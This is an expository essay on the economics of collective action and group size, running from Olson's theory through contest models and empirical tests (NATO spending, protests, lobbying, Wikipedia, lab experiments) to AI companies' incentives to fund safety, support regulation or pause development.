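Oliver and Marwell also give the other members a larger role than Olson did. Once a few people have paid for an office, a mailing or the plans for a march, the rest can join in with little effort or expense, and a larger interest group has more people to draw on. They add that how much numbers help depends on who is in the group. Movements rarely start among people who are all equally poor. They need some members with education, free time or an income that their opponents cannot take away.

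A few rich people or large firms often get what they want from a government while millions of consumers do not. This looks like evidence that small groups have an advantage, but Oliver and Marwell argue that the rich succeed because of their wealth, not their small numbers.

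## 2001 to 2026: contests between groups and costs of taking part

In the models of Olson, Chamberlin, and Oliver and Marwell, a group gets its good if its members give enough. But a group that wants a tariff often faces another that wants to stop it, and the outcome then depends on how much each side gives relative to the other. A century ago, Vilfredo Pareto described an extreme case, a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one person. He expected that person to fight hard and the thousand to resist weakly, so the measure would probably pass.

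Olson and his critics of the 1970s would have agreed with Pareto, because the thousand are defending a sum they divide among themselves. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), the economists Esteban and Ray argued that even in this case the larger group may be likelier to win, if the burden on each member rises steeply enough with effort.

### A contest between ten people and eighty

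In their model, several groups each want a different outcome, and only one can have it. The prize may have a public part, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full, and a private part, which the members divide equally. A shorter working day is an example of the first, and an extra $1 billion for Medicare is an example of the second. If a group has N members, each stands to gain

*w* = public part + (private part)/N

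Each member chooses an effort *a*, in hours or money, which costs him *v*(*a*). A group's chance of winning, *p*, is its share of A, the total effort of all the groups. A member's expected payoff is therefore *pw* − *v*(*a*). He takes everyone else's effort as given and works until a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to his expected prize:

(1 − *p*)*w*/A = *v*′(*a*)

The result depends on the elasticity of marginal cost, which is the percentage by which the cost of the last bit of effort rises when effort rises by 1 per cent. It is 0 if every unit of effort costs the same, 1 if costs rise with the square of effort, and 2 if they rise with the cube. If this elasticity is above 1 at every level of effort, the larger group is more likely to win even if the prize is wholly private.

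Suppose a group of 10 and a group of 80 compete for a prize of 800, which the winning group will divide equally. Each member of the small group stands to gain 80, and each member of the large group 10. If both groups put in 80 units of effort, members of the small group give 8 each and members of the large group 1 each. With quadratic costs, the last bit of effort costs a member of the large group an eighth as much as a member of the small one. Each member's share of the prize is also an eighth as large, so the groups are evenly matched. With cubic costs, the last bit of effort costs a member of the large group only a sixty-fourth as much, so the large group's members have reason to do more. Spreading the effort over more people lowers its total cost, and when costs rise steeply enough, this saving outweighs the smaller shares.

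With two groups, dividing one group's condition by the other's gives the odds that the larger one wins. If L and S stand for the larger and the smaller group and α for the elasticity,

*p*<sub>L</sub>/*p*<sub>S</sub> = [(*w*<sub>L</sub>/*w*<sub>S</sub>)(N<sub>L</sub>/N<sub>S</sub>)<sup>α</sup>]<sup>1/(1+α)</sup>

The table gives the chance that the group of 80 beats the group of 10.

| Elasticity of marginal cost | Cost of effort *a* | Prize wholly private | Prize wholly public |
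|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | *a* | 11% | 50% |
| **½** | *a*<sup>1.5</sup> | 33% | 67% |
| **1** | *a*² | 50% | 74% |
| **2** | *a*³ | 67% | 80% |

The article's summary lists quadratic costs among the cases where the larger group does better, but its equations give a tie in that case if the prize is wholly private. In Pareto's example, the thousand win about once in a thousand contests if every unit of effort costs the same, half the time with quadratic costs and 91 per cent of the time with cubic costs. Esteban and Ray prove that the condition applies both when comparing groups within one contest and when a single group grows while its rivals respond.

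If the elasticity α is below 1, the larger group can still have the advantage if enough of the prize is public. Growth always helps once the public part makes up at least 1 − α of what each member would gain. Suppose α is ½ and winning gives each member a public benefit worth 20 plus an equal share of a private prize of 800. The public part is a fifth of each member's gain in a group of 10 and half in a group of 40, so growth hurts the group until it has 40 members and helps it after that. Against a group of 10 competing for the same kind of prize, a group of 40 wins 46 per cent of the time, a group of 160 wins 50 per cent and a group of 640 wins 59 per cent.

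Winning more often does not always make a group's members better off. With cubic costs and a private prize of 800, the group of 80 wins two contests in three, but each member expects to gain about 6.7, compared with about 26 in the group of 10. Esteban and Ray show that members of larger groups always expect to gain less when the prize is wholly private and more when it is wholly public.

### How realistic the cost condition is

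Esteban and Ray argue that marginal cost should rise because people who give more time have less left for everything else, and people who can't borrow freely have to cut increasingly important spending. They expect both effects to be strongest for poor people, so they predict broad coalitions in disputes over welfare and job training, and small, narrow lobbies in disputes over tariffs and tax cuts, where rich members can pay with money.

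The elasticity condition must also hold for very small efforts, since each member of a large group contributes very little. The model assumes that marginal cost starts at zero, but in practice the first dollar costs a dollar, and the hundredth costs most people little more. If the marginal cost of effort *a* is 1 + *a*, doubling effort from 0.1 to 0.2 raises marginal cost only from 1.1 to 1.2, an elasticity of about 0.1. When the prize is private, a large enough group would then put in no effort, because no member's share would be worth even the first unit.

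Esteban and Ray also appeal to the maxim "divide and conquer". If small groups were more effective, they argue, splitting up an opponent would only make it stronger. Their model doesn't explain the maxim, though. With cubic costs, a group of 10 wins a third of the time against a united group of 80. If the 80 split into eight groups of 10, each seeking the whole 800 for itself, the original group becomes one of nine identical groups and wins only a ninth of the time. Each splinter wins less often than the united group did, but the eight together win eight-ninths of the time, up from two-thirds. The model leaves out whatever makes division useful to rulers in practice, such as the chance to buy off one faction with what another has lost.

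The model also assumes a fixed rule for how the winners share the private part of the prize. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* (Nitzan and Ueda, 2011) lets each group choose its own rule and allows some groups to be more efficient than others. A group could, for instance, give more to members who worked harder. This selective incentive should reduce free riding in groups of any size, provided that members can observe one another's effort.

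### A small fixed cost brings back Olson's result

Before contributing a useful amount, a member usually has to learn about the issue, find the organization and perhaps travel to a meeting. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, first applied Esteban and Ray's cost assumption to the standard setting, where a group provides a good without competing against other groups, and found that the results still held. They then added a small fixed cost of this kind for each contributor. With this cost, a large group gets none of the good if the good is rival enough.

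Suppose, for example, that effort *a* costs *a*², that the members' efforts add up to G, and that each member of a group of *n* enjoys G/*n*<sup>*r*</sup> units worth 20 each, where *r* again measures rivalness. A unit of effort is then worth 20/*n*<sup>*r*</sup> to the member who makes it, so he contributes 10/*n*<sup>*r*</sup> units, which leaves him 100/*n*<sup>2*r*</sup> better off than if he had contributed nothing. In the table, *r* is ¼.

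| Members | Each gives | Units each enjoys | Net gain to a member from his own gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| **100** | 3.2 | 100 | 10 |
| **10,000** | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| **1,000,000** | 0.3 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

Without a fixed cost, members of the largest group do best by far. But if taking part has a fixed cost of 1, nobody in a group of a million contributes, because each would give up 1 to gain 0.1, and they all lose the 10,000 units.

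Conlon and Pecorino (2022), in *Public good provision with participation costs*, showed that if each person's benefit from a fixed total of a good falls towards zero as the group grows, a fixed cost of any size stops contributions once the group is large enough. This is because a member's gain from his own contribution also falls towards zero, even if everyone is getting more and more of the good. The result corrected Pecorino and Temimi's view that large groups would still provide goods with low rivalness.

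The group size at which contributions stop depends on how rival the good is. In the example, a fixed cost of 1 stops contributions in groups of more than 10 if the good is fully rival, more than 100 if *r* is ½, and more than 10,000 if *r* is ¼. If *r* is 0.1, the limit is ten billion, more than the number of people alive. The theorem is therefore true for mildly rival goods but may never matter for them. If the good is not rival at all, a member's own contribution leaves him 100 better off in a group of any size, so the fixed cost of 1 does not stop him.

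A fixed cost can also reverse the outcome of a contest. In the contest between 10 people and 80 with cubic costs, suppose that everyone who takes part also bears a fixed cost of 0.15, which is 1.5 per cent of what a member of the large group hopes to win. All ten members of the small group still take part. In the large group only ten do and the other 70 free ride, because an eleventh participant would raise his expected prize by less than his effort and the fixed cost together. The large group's chance of winning falls from 67 per cent to 33 per cent.

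Earlier work by Pecorino had found that firms lobbying for a tariff could keep cooperating in a large group if they faced the same choice repeatedly. Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, found that small fixed costs of taking part make this cooperation break down in large groups. It can survive, even when the good is fully rival, if people enjoy the good directly instead of earning money from it. This is presumably because a firm's share of the industry's gain from a tariff shrinks as the group grows, until it no longer covers the fixed cost, whereas people who each give 10 towards a fully rival good get 10 units each, whatever the size of the group.

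### When members can only take part or stay out

People often can choose only whether to contribute, not how much, as when they decide whether to sign a petition or join a strike. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, studied a group that gets a collective good only if at least *k* members contribute, where *k* is more than one. The good is worth 1 to every member, contributing costs *c*, and nobody gets a refund if too few contribute. Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma is the case where *k* is 1, so a single volunteer is enough.

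The members are all alike and can't agree on who should contribute, so each contributes with the same probability. As in the volunteer's dilemma, members who contribute only some of the time must do equally well by contributing and by holding back. The chance that exactly *k* − 1 of the others contribute, making a member's own contribution decisive, must therefore equal *c*. Two different probabilities of contributing can meet this condition, and nobody contributing is always an equilibrium too. Nöldeke and Peña study the equilibrium that is best for the group.

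In that outcome, both the chance of success and each member's payoff fall as the group grows, even though the good is non-rival. If six contributors are needed and *c* is 0.2, a group of seven succeeds about 97 per cent of the time and a group of 22 about 47 per cent, while in a group of 23 nobody contributes. In a larger group each member contributes less often and the number of contributors varies more, so any one person is less likely to be the sixth. Beyond 22 members that chance is always below 0.2, so contributing is never worthwhile.

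The chance of success falls much less with group size if fewer contributors are needed. When two are needed (*k* = 2) and the cost is the same, the chance is about 96 per cent in a group of three, 79 per cent in a group of ten and 73 per cent in a group of a hundred, and it never falls below 72 per cent. If *k* is 2 and *c* is below about 0.11, large groups also waste more, because the average number of contributors eventually rises with group size while the chance of success keeps falling.

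Like Diekmann's, this result depends on members not knowing who should act. A group that could agree on which *k* members should contribute would succeed at any size. Nöldeke and Peña also note that the comparisons give quite different results when members' costs and benefits differ and each member knows only their own. In one such version of the volunteer's dilemma, members' payoffs rise with group size.

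Olson returned to the problem in an article with the economist Avinash Dixit, published in 2000, two years after Olson's death. In their model, people first decide whether to take part, and those who do then bargain over the good. When the group needs only some of its members, each hopes that enough others will take part, and large groups are very unlikely to provide the good. Even a small cost of taking part brings the chance that they do close to zero.

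Battaglini and Palfrey (2023), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study a group that succeeds only if some fraction of its members take part, and whose members know only their own costs of doing so. An organizer asks members about their costs and tells some of them to act, under rules that give members reason to answer honestly and follow instructions. In the limit, as the group grows, the best such organization succeeds no more often than an unorganized group. But where the chance of success falls to zero, it falls much more slowly with an organization, so very large groups can still have a good chance. In the 2024 version, they add that a simple organization based on volunteers does nearly as well as the best possible one in large groups. This agrees with the political entrepreneur's role in smaller groups, and it goes further than Olson did in 1971, since the organizer needs neither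 private benefits nor compulsion.

### The theory fifty years after Olson's book

Reviews published in 2015, for the fiftieth anniversary of Olson's book, broadly agreed that his claim about group size holds best when the good is rival, contributions add up, members take one another's contributions as given and taking part is costly. His weaker claim, that larger groups fall further short of their best amount of the good, has fewer exceptions than the claim that they get less of it in total. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argued that the number of privileged and latent groups in a society depends on politics, technology and culture as well as on economic factors and group size.

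Some exceptions arise when contributions reinforce one another. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, simulated people who copy whoever does better and who divide their group's proceeds equally. In some groups, each further contribution adds more than the last. Cooperation was hardest in groups of moderate size and easier in large ones, where the reinforcement had built up. Large groups have this advantage only if contributions keep reinforcing one another however many there are, which would happen in few real projects.

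The table shows how the effect of group size depends on the assumptions. In every row the members are alike, so the table leaves out the advantage that Oliver and Marwell found in large groups with unequal members.

| Situation | Rivalness of the good or prize | Cost of effort | Fixed cost of taking part | Effect of a larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contest** | None | Same for every unit | None | No effect on the chance of winning |
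| **Contest** | None | Rising | None | Likelier to win, and members gain more |
| **Contest** | Partial or complete | Same for every unit | None | Less likely to win |
| **Contest** | Partial | Rising, elasticity below 1 | None | May be less likely to win at first, but likelier beyond some size |
| **Contest** | Complete | Rising, elasticity exactly 1 | None | No effect on the chance of winning |
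| **Contest** | Complete | Rising, elasticity above 1 | None | Likelier to win, but members gain less |
| **Contest** | Complete | Rising, elasticity above 1 | Small | Can become less likely to win |
| **No opponent** | Complete | Rising, elasticity above 1 | None | More of the good in total |
| **No opponent** | Any that persists as the group grows | Rising | Small | None of the good beyond some size |
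| **No opponent** | None | All or nothing, several contributors needed | The contribution itself | Less likely to get the good, unless members can settle who contributes |

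## 1966 to 2026: tests of the group-size claim

To settle the dispute, a study would have to compare small and large groups that want the same good at the same cost, and record both what each member gave and what the group got. Few studies come close. James's committees were all small, and the evidence on union membership and patrons is about how groups are funded rather than how many members they have. The best-known field studies have other gaps.

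### NATO in 1964

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, tested whether large members of an alliance pay more than their share. They treated the good NATO provided, deterrence of a Soviet attack, as close to non-rival. Once NATO was defending Germany and France, they wrote, defending Belgium too cost almost nothing extra, although a new member on the enemy's border might cost more.

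Unlike Olson's book, Olson and Zeckhauser's "An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966) includes the income effect that Chamberlin later used, so in its model a country that gets free protection from its allies usually still buys some defence itself. The larger country still bears a disproportionate share. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice the population and income of Little Atlantis, and the same tastes, and provides two thirds of their joint defence. Both countries enjoy the same total, so another unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, but it costs both the same. Either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to cut back, so Big Atlantis ends up paying more than two thirds.

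Olson and Zeckhauser ranked fourteen NATO members by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the share of national product they spent on defence. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9.0 per cent, and Luxembourg came last in both, spending 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49. A correlation of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not very strong. Most of the weakness comes from Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, more than any member except the United States. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which was not a NATO concern. Without Portugal the correlation would be about 0.73.

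Olson and Zeckhauser's best evidence concerns the pipelines and supply depots that the allies built together. The members had negotiated what percentage of these costs each would pay, so a country that wanted another depot paid only its percentage of the price. Olson's argument implies that splitting the cost of each extra unit in this way should remove the large members' extra burden. For this spending, the correlation between a member's size and the share of its income that it paid was −0.54, which means that smaller members tended to pay larger shares. This reversal is hard to explain by a stronger sense of duty among large countries. Olson and Zeckhauser point out, however, that the depots stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, so smaller members also had private reasons to pay.

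They found similar patterns outside NATO. Among 97 members of the United Nations, the larger economies did better at meeting their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.40. Larger donors of foreign aid gave a larger share of their income in 1960, but the relationship in another set of figures, for twelve countries in 1962, was too weak to rule out chance. Aid is partly a private good for the donor, since many countries gave mainly to their past or present colonies.

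All of these results concern the size of the member countries, and none compares an alliance of few countries with an alliance of many. Hardin, Oliver and Marwell also expected the members with the largest stakes to make most of the contributions, so a high correlation does not favour Olson over them.

### NATO in 2026

The 1964 pattern no longer holds. Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) gives NATO's estimates for 2026. The table compares them with the figures Olson and Zeckhauser used, listing members roughly in order of the current size of their economies.

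| Member | Defence share of national product, 1964 | Defence share of GDP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 9.0% | 3.17% |
| **Germany** (West Germany in 1964) | 5.5% | 2.69% |
| **United Kingdom** | 7.0% | 2.56% |
| **France** | 6.7% | 2.22% |
| **Italy** | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| **Poland** | not a member | 4.68% |
| **Belgium** | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| **Portugal** | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| **Greece** | 4.2% | 3.65% |
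| **Lithuania** | not a member | 5.33% |
| **Latvia** | not a member | 4.92% |
| **Estonia** | not a member | 5.1% |

Among the alliance's five largest economies, the share of GDP spent on defence still follows the exact order of size. But the three Baltic states, whose economies are among the smallest, spend a larger share than any of the five, as does Poland. Denmark, Norway and Sweden spend more than 3 per cent.

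Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed for this. They wrote that a country near the enemy may value defence more and will then pay more than its share, even if it is no richer than its allies. They also thought that a country in extreme danger may not cut its own effort at all when it gets free protection, as when Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength was growing. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute with spending data alone, because almost any ranking can be made to fit unless somebody measures the threat to each country separately.

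The United States still accounts for a larger share of NATO's defence spending than of the alliance's combined GDP, though the gap has narrowed. According to *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis by the Estonian research centre ICDS, the United States will spend about $850 billion this year and the other members about $634 billion. This puts the US share of spending at 57 per cent, down from 70 per cent in 2021. Its share of combined GDP, calculated from the same figures, is about 52 per cent.

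The other allies raised their defence spending by nearly 20 per cent in 2025 (NATO 2026), while American spending fell slightly, according to the German broadcaster DW. The change is in the direction predicted by Olson and Zeckhauser's model, in which a country that expects less free protection buys more of its own. But Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the American president was pressing the allies to spend more, so the data cannot show how much of the rise was a response to American spending.

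In 2014 the allies agreed on a target of 2 per cent of GDP, and their response to it doesn't fit the model very well. ICDS counts twelve members that only just passed the target in 2025, and ten that will be slightly above it this year. If each country weighed only its own gain against its own cost, there would be no reason for so many to stop at the same round number. NATO publishes every member's figure each year, much like the list of who has paid that Rothenberg suggested to Olson. This did not work quickly, as three members were still below the target in 2025, eleven years after they agreed to it.

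### Riots and campus protests

Oliver and Marwell began their 1988 article with two studies in which larger groups acted more. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman (1970) analysed the 1960s riots in black neighbourhoods of American cities and concluded that the larger a city's black population, the more likely a disorder was. "Nothing else appears to matter," he wrote. Scott and El-Assal (1969) found that the number of students was the only significant predictor of demonstrations and other disturbances at American colleges.

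It is unclear what collective good the rioters were producing, or whether they were producing one. Some may have wanted better treatment from the police or the city, which every black resident would have enjoyed without taking anything from the others. Others may have wanted revenge, excitement or looted goods, which are private benefits. The student protests fit the theory better, because a change in a university's rules applies to everybody enrolled there.

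Marwell explained the campus result in 1970 with an early version of the critical-mass argument. If one student in a hundred is ready to demonstrate over some event, and it takes twenty to start a demonstration, a college with 1,000 students has ten such people on average and will have at least twenty about three times in a thousand. A college with 2,000 students has enough a little over half the time, and one with 4,000 almost always does.

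These studies are good evidence against the view that large groups do nothing, but much weaker evidence against Olson, because a count of events does not measure effort per person. If one city has ten times as many residents as another and each resident is half as likely to start a riot, the larger city will still have five times as many riots, even though each of its residents does less, as Olson said. Oliver and Marwell make the same distinction about power cuts, where a larger share of homes may call the company in a small outage, although a large outage produces more calls.

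A count of events also does not measure success. A large university may have ten demonstrations a year and concede nothing, while a small college may change a rule after one meeting with the dean. To compare the theories, one would need to know how many people shared the grievance, how many of them took part, and what they won.

Oliver and Marwell also observe that black Americans and women have built much larger movements than Armenian-Americans or paraplegics have. This comparison has the same weakness, since a movement cannot have more members than its constituency, and the four groups also wanted different things.

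### Industries that lobby

A tariff on a whole product line is nearly non-rival for the firms that make the product. Olson's argument suggests that industries with few firms should win more protection. Jonathan Pincus's *Pressure Groups and the Pattern of Tariffs* (1975) found some support for this in the American tariff of 1824, under which concentrated industries tended to get higher duties. Later studies of tariffs and quotas have mixed results, and some find that concentration makes no difference or is associated with less protection.

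Even a consistent result would not have shown which side was right. Suppose a tariff is worth 5 million to an industry. Each firm gains 1 million if the industry has five equal firms, and 10,000 if it has 500. Olson and his critics both predict that the five will do better, his critics because each firm's own gain is a hundred times smaller in the second industry. Their predictions differ only if each of the 500 firms gains as much as each of the five did, and the usual measures of concentration do not identify such cases. Governments also have their own reasons for granting tariffs, since an industry of many small firms may employ a lot of voters.

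Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2012), in *Competition and Political Organization*, studied how American industries lobby on trade rather than what they win. More competitive sectors did more of their lobbying through a sector-wide trade association, while firms in concentrated sectors with distinct products did more of it individually. That is the opposite of what one would expect if small groups simply found it easier to cooperate.

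Bombardini and Trebbi explain why firms in competitive sectors are more likely to lobby together by looking at what the firms ask for. A firm with few close rivals can profit from a tariff on its own product alone, which is nearly a private good, like the duty on wire in Stigler's example. In a competitive sector, a firm that raises its price loses customers to the others, so it does better if the tariff covers all their products. The finding doesn't refute Olson, since a firm with a large enough stake doesn't need partners, but it means that the number of joint campaigns is a poor measure of how well an industry looks after its interests.

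### The Chinese Wikipedia

The Chinese-language Wikipedia, whose articles are completely non-rival, provides something close to a natural experiment. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked the site in mainland China, and it lost a large part of its readers and contributors at once. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still use it, and for them only the size of the group they were writing for had changed.

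Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute: A Natural Experiment at Chinese Wikipedia*, found that when the government blocked some contributors, those it had not blocked cut their contributions by about 43 per cent on average. Olson and Chamberlin would both have expected the remaining contributors to write more, or at least no less. In Chamberlin's example, each person gives 1 in a group of a hundred and 9 in a group of ten.

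Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop in contributions to the smaller audience. People enjoy being read, thanked and argued with, and larger groups offer more of this. In support, Zhang and Zhu found that the contributors who seemed to value such contact most also cut back most. Contributors may also have had less to do, since there were fewer new articles to correct and extend. The block removed readers and fellow writers at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

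Olson could call an appreciative audience a selective incentive, because only contributors get it. But he expected social rewards to work only where people know one another. Here they seem to have worked among strangers, and to have become stronger as the group grew.

### Laboratory groups of up to 100

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 while keeping each member's return on a contribution the same. Each member had fifty tokens in each of ten rounds. A token kept earned its owner 1 cent, and a token given to the group earned every member a fixed fraction of a cent. When the return was 0.30, members faced the prisoner's dilemma that illustrated Hardin's argument, so a self-interested member would give nothing in a group of any size. But people did give, and the groups of 40 and 100 gave more of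 their tokens on average than the groups of 4 and 10. At a return of 0.75, size made no discernible difference.

Isaac and colleagues then ran groups of 40 with a return of only 0.03. Giving declined over the rounds, and these groups did about as badly as small groups with a return of 0.30. The return would drop from 0.30 to 0.03 if a good were fully rival and the group grew from four to forty, since a benefit of 1.2 cents per token gives four people 0.30 cents each and forty people 0.03 cents each. In both groups, full cooperation would have gained each member only 10 cents a round, compared with $14.50 in a group of 100 at a return of 0.30. Milder crowding also reduced giving. Groups of ten with a return of 0.30 gave less than groups of four with a return of 0.75, although a token was worth 3 cents in total to either group.

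Most participants were students playing for up to three extra points on their course mark, and the rounds lasted several days. Anyone who missed a round counted as giving nothing, which should have lowered measured giving. Giving was somewhat higher in three sessions with 40 people playing for cash. There were only three groups of 100 at each rate of return. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports later experiments with groups of up to 100. These large groups also provided the good as well as small groups did, even though one person's gift made almost no difference. Small changes in each member's return strongly affected giving in the large groups.

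Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, tested cooperation when the shared benefit has a limit. They recruited 1,195 people online, told each the size of their group, from 3 to 100, and let each choose once whether to cooperate. Cooperating cost 10 cents and added 5 cents to every member's pay, including the cooperator's, but cooperators after the tenth added nothing. On the fitted lines, the share who cooperated rose by about 23 percentage points between groups of 3 and 15, then fell by about 15 points between 15 and 100. They put the turning point at 15 because cooperation peaked there in their data, which makes the rise and the fall look more certain than they are. The falling share doesn't mean a smaller benefit, because a group of 100 needs only a tenth of its members to reach the limit.

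In an earlier experiment, Capraro and Barcelo found that cooperation rose with group size when each contribution was worth the same to every member regardless of how many members there were, and fell when members divided a fixed benefit. Chamberlin and Hardin drew this distinction in the 1970s.

### Which side the tests favour

The table includes the weakest-link experiments described earlier, because they are the clearest case of a non-rival good that larger groups fail to provide.

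| Test | Rivalness of the good | Effect of size | Whom it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NATO forces** | Low | Larger members paid larger shares in 1964, but several small ones pay more in 2026 | Neither side |
| **Riots and campus protests** | Low, where there was a good | More events in larger populations | Only those who say large groups do not act |
| **Tariff lobbying** | Low for a whole sector, high for one firm's product | Mixed | Neither side |
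| **Chinese Wikipedia** | None | Each member gave less in a smaller group | Olson and Chamberlin |
| **Laboratory, fixed return per member** | None | Larger groups gave as much or more | Olson |
| **Laboratory, return falls with size** | High | Larger groups gave less, or as little | Neither side |
| **Laboratory, weakest link** | None | Larger groups coordinated worse | Critics who look only at rivalness |

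The laboratory results with a fixed return are the strongest evidence against Olson, because the experiments vary only the number of members. They do not confirm his critics' theory, however. Chamberlin and Hardin also assumed that people are self-interested, and self-interested people would have given nothing in these experiments. Large groups did well partly because many participants were less selfish than either side assumed.

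The Wikipedia result goes against both sides for a similar reason, but it comes from one website and one event. The weakest-link results matter mainly for goods that need every member to contribute, and few lobbying campaigns or protests need that.

Nobody has run an experiment of this kind on the groups that most worried Olson, those with thousands of members who each stand to gain a little from something expensive. A hundred students with fifty tokens each are very different from such a group. Laboratory experiments also can't test his guess that large groups mostly want expensive goods, because the experimenter sets the cost.

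## 2013 to 2026: what each view predicts for a few AI leaders

The leading AI companies look like one of Olson's small groups. There are only a handful, each can see much of what the others do, and most say publicly that they want AI to be safe. But the group with the shared interest could be the companies, the governments behind them, or everyone an accident could hurt.

### Whose loss counts

Suppose five companies could take three precautions against a serious accident, each costing 10. The table shows how much expected loss each precaution prevents.

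| Precaution | Loss prevented for everyone | For the five companies together | For the largest company | Who gains by paying 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | The largest company alone |
| **Second** | 500 | 25 | 7.5 | The five companies, if they share the cost |
| **Third** | 100 | 5 | 1.5 | Only the public as a whole |

The five companies are a privileged group for the first precaution, because the largest would buy it alone. But that company bears only 1.5 per cent of the total loss, so it would stop at one precaution, although the public would gain from all three. Even if the five companies cooperated perfectly, they would buy only the first two.

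In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give several reasons why a company may bear little of the harm it causes. The people harmed may not be its customers, in which case they cannot take their business elsewhere. A company cannot pay for more damage than it has money to cover, and future generations cannot penalize or stop it. To examine a bad case, they assume that companies care only about profit, an assumption they call implausible.

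Governments count more of the loss than companies do, because they answer to people who are neither owners nor customers. But they have little reason to count harm abroad, and they are also rivals. More governments may be involved than the list of leading companies suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Several were run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. A few companies have to act if only the most advanced systems are dangerous, but all 72 programmes do if any careless one could cause the disaster. Neither Olson nor his critics would expect much from the larger group without outside help.

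### Published safety research

Developing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in an AI system costs the same however many companies use it. The company that develops it can use it without publishing it, so publishing makes only other companies' systems safer. That matters to the publisher if an accident at one company would hurt them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of an "AI Three Mile Island" (named after the American nuclear accident of 1979), which could make the public lose trust in the whole industry.

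If publishing the method costs a company 2, because its rivals' products improve, and safer rivals are worth 3 to it, the company will publish. One publisher is enough whether there are five companies or fifty. Olson would expect a few leaders to produce some research this way, with the largest doing most of it. He would also expect less research as the industry grew. If fifty companies divide the market that five had, safer rivals may be worth only 0.3 to each, and none will publish unless the cost of publishing has fallen below that.

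Hardin, Oliver and Marwell would expect growth to do no harm if each company still had as much to lose from an accident. Growth might even help, since a larger field is more likely to include a company, university or donor that cares enough to pay. The two views therefore differ more about this good than about any other discussed here. One could compare them by tracking whether total published safety research rises or falls as companies enter the industry.

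Several recent papers argue that companies will spend too little on goods like this. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that preparing the whole industry to respond when prevention fails has diffuse benefits and concentrated costs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that free riding keeps spending on safety too low even when everybody sees the benefit. Both papers are probably right, but they don't help us choose between Olson and his critics, because both sides agree that groups provide less of these goods than would be best.

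Safety research may be harder to share in practice. Askell and colleagues note that researchers can struggle to separate ideas, data and code from their company's product plans. The more a publication helps rivals compete, the more its publisher loses. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that companies coordinate their safety research, which would at least spread this loss among them.

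### Rules that bind every company

A law that makes developers test their systems applies to all of them, and lobbying for it costs about the same however many it covers. Newcomers to the industry are therefore possible allies, as they are for firms that want a tariff. Olson and his critics would both expect the leading companies to be able to lobby for rules they want, and would disagree mostly about everyone else. Olson would expect the millions of people who use AI, or whose work it affects, to stay unorganized unless someone offers them private benefits. His critics would say that a few rich donors or existing associations could be the critical mass.

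Companies can have selfish reasons to want such rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that requiring every leading developer to carry insurance could raise their profits as well as public welfare by making an industry-wide disaster less likely. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the University of Chicago's public policy school, similarly says that companies may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals (UChicago Harris, 2026).

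AI leaders might also try to write and enforce the rules themselves. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples: the nuclear industry's self-regulating body, which inspects power plants, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally rate the nuclear body higher. A likely reason is that a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. This supports Olson's view of compulsion, although two industries are a very small sample.

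### Restraint on the pace of development

Suppose five equal companies can each pause their riskiest work at a cost of 10 in lost business. Each pause lowers the risk of a disaster by an amount worth 4 to every company. A company that pauses alone has a net loss of 6. If all five pause, each gets a benefit of 20 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 10.

If one company has three times as much at stake as the others, a pause is worth 12 to it, so it will pause alone and gain 2. If there are ten companies instead, each handling half as much of the risk, a pause is worth 2 to an ordinary company and 6 to the company with the triple stake, which no longer pauses.

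| Situation | Value of one pause to an ordinary company | To the company with triple the stake | Who pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five equal companies** | 4 | none exists | Nobody |
| **Five companies, one with triple the stake** | 4 | 12 | That company |
| **Ten companies, one with triple the stake** | 2 | 6 | Nobody |
| **Five companies, one with triple the stake, and rivals take up half of the paused work** | 2 | 6 | Nobody |

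The smallest number of equal companies that would gain by pausing together also rises, from three in the group of five to six in the group of ten.

The example assumes that a company loses 10 by pausing, whatever its size. If a company that handles half as much of the risk loses only half as much, it loses 5, and the company with the triple stake still pauses because it gains 6. The number of companies matters here only if a smaller company achieves less by pausing but loses no less. That seems plausible if the main loss is the company's place in a race.

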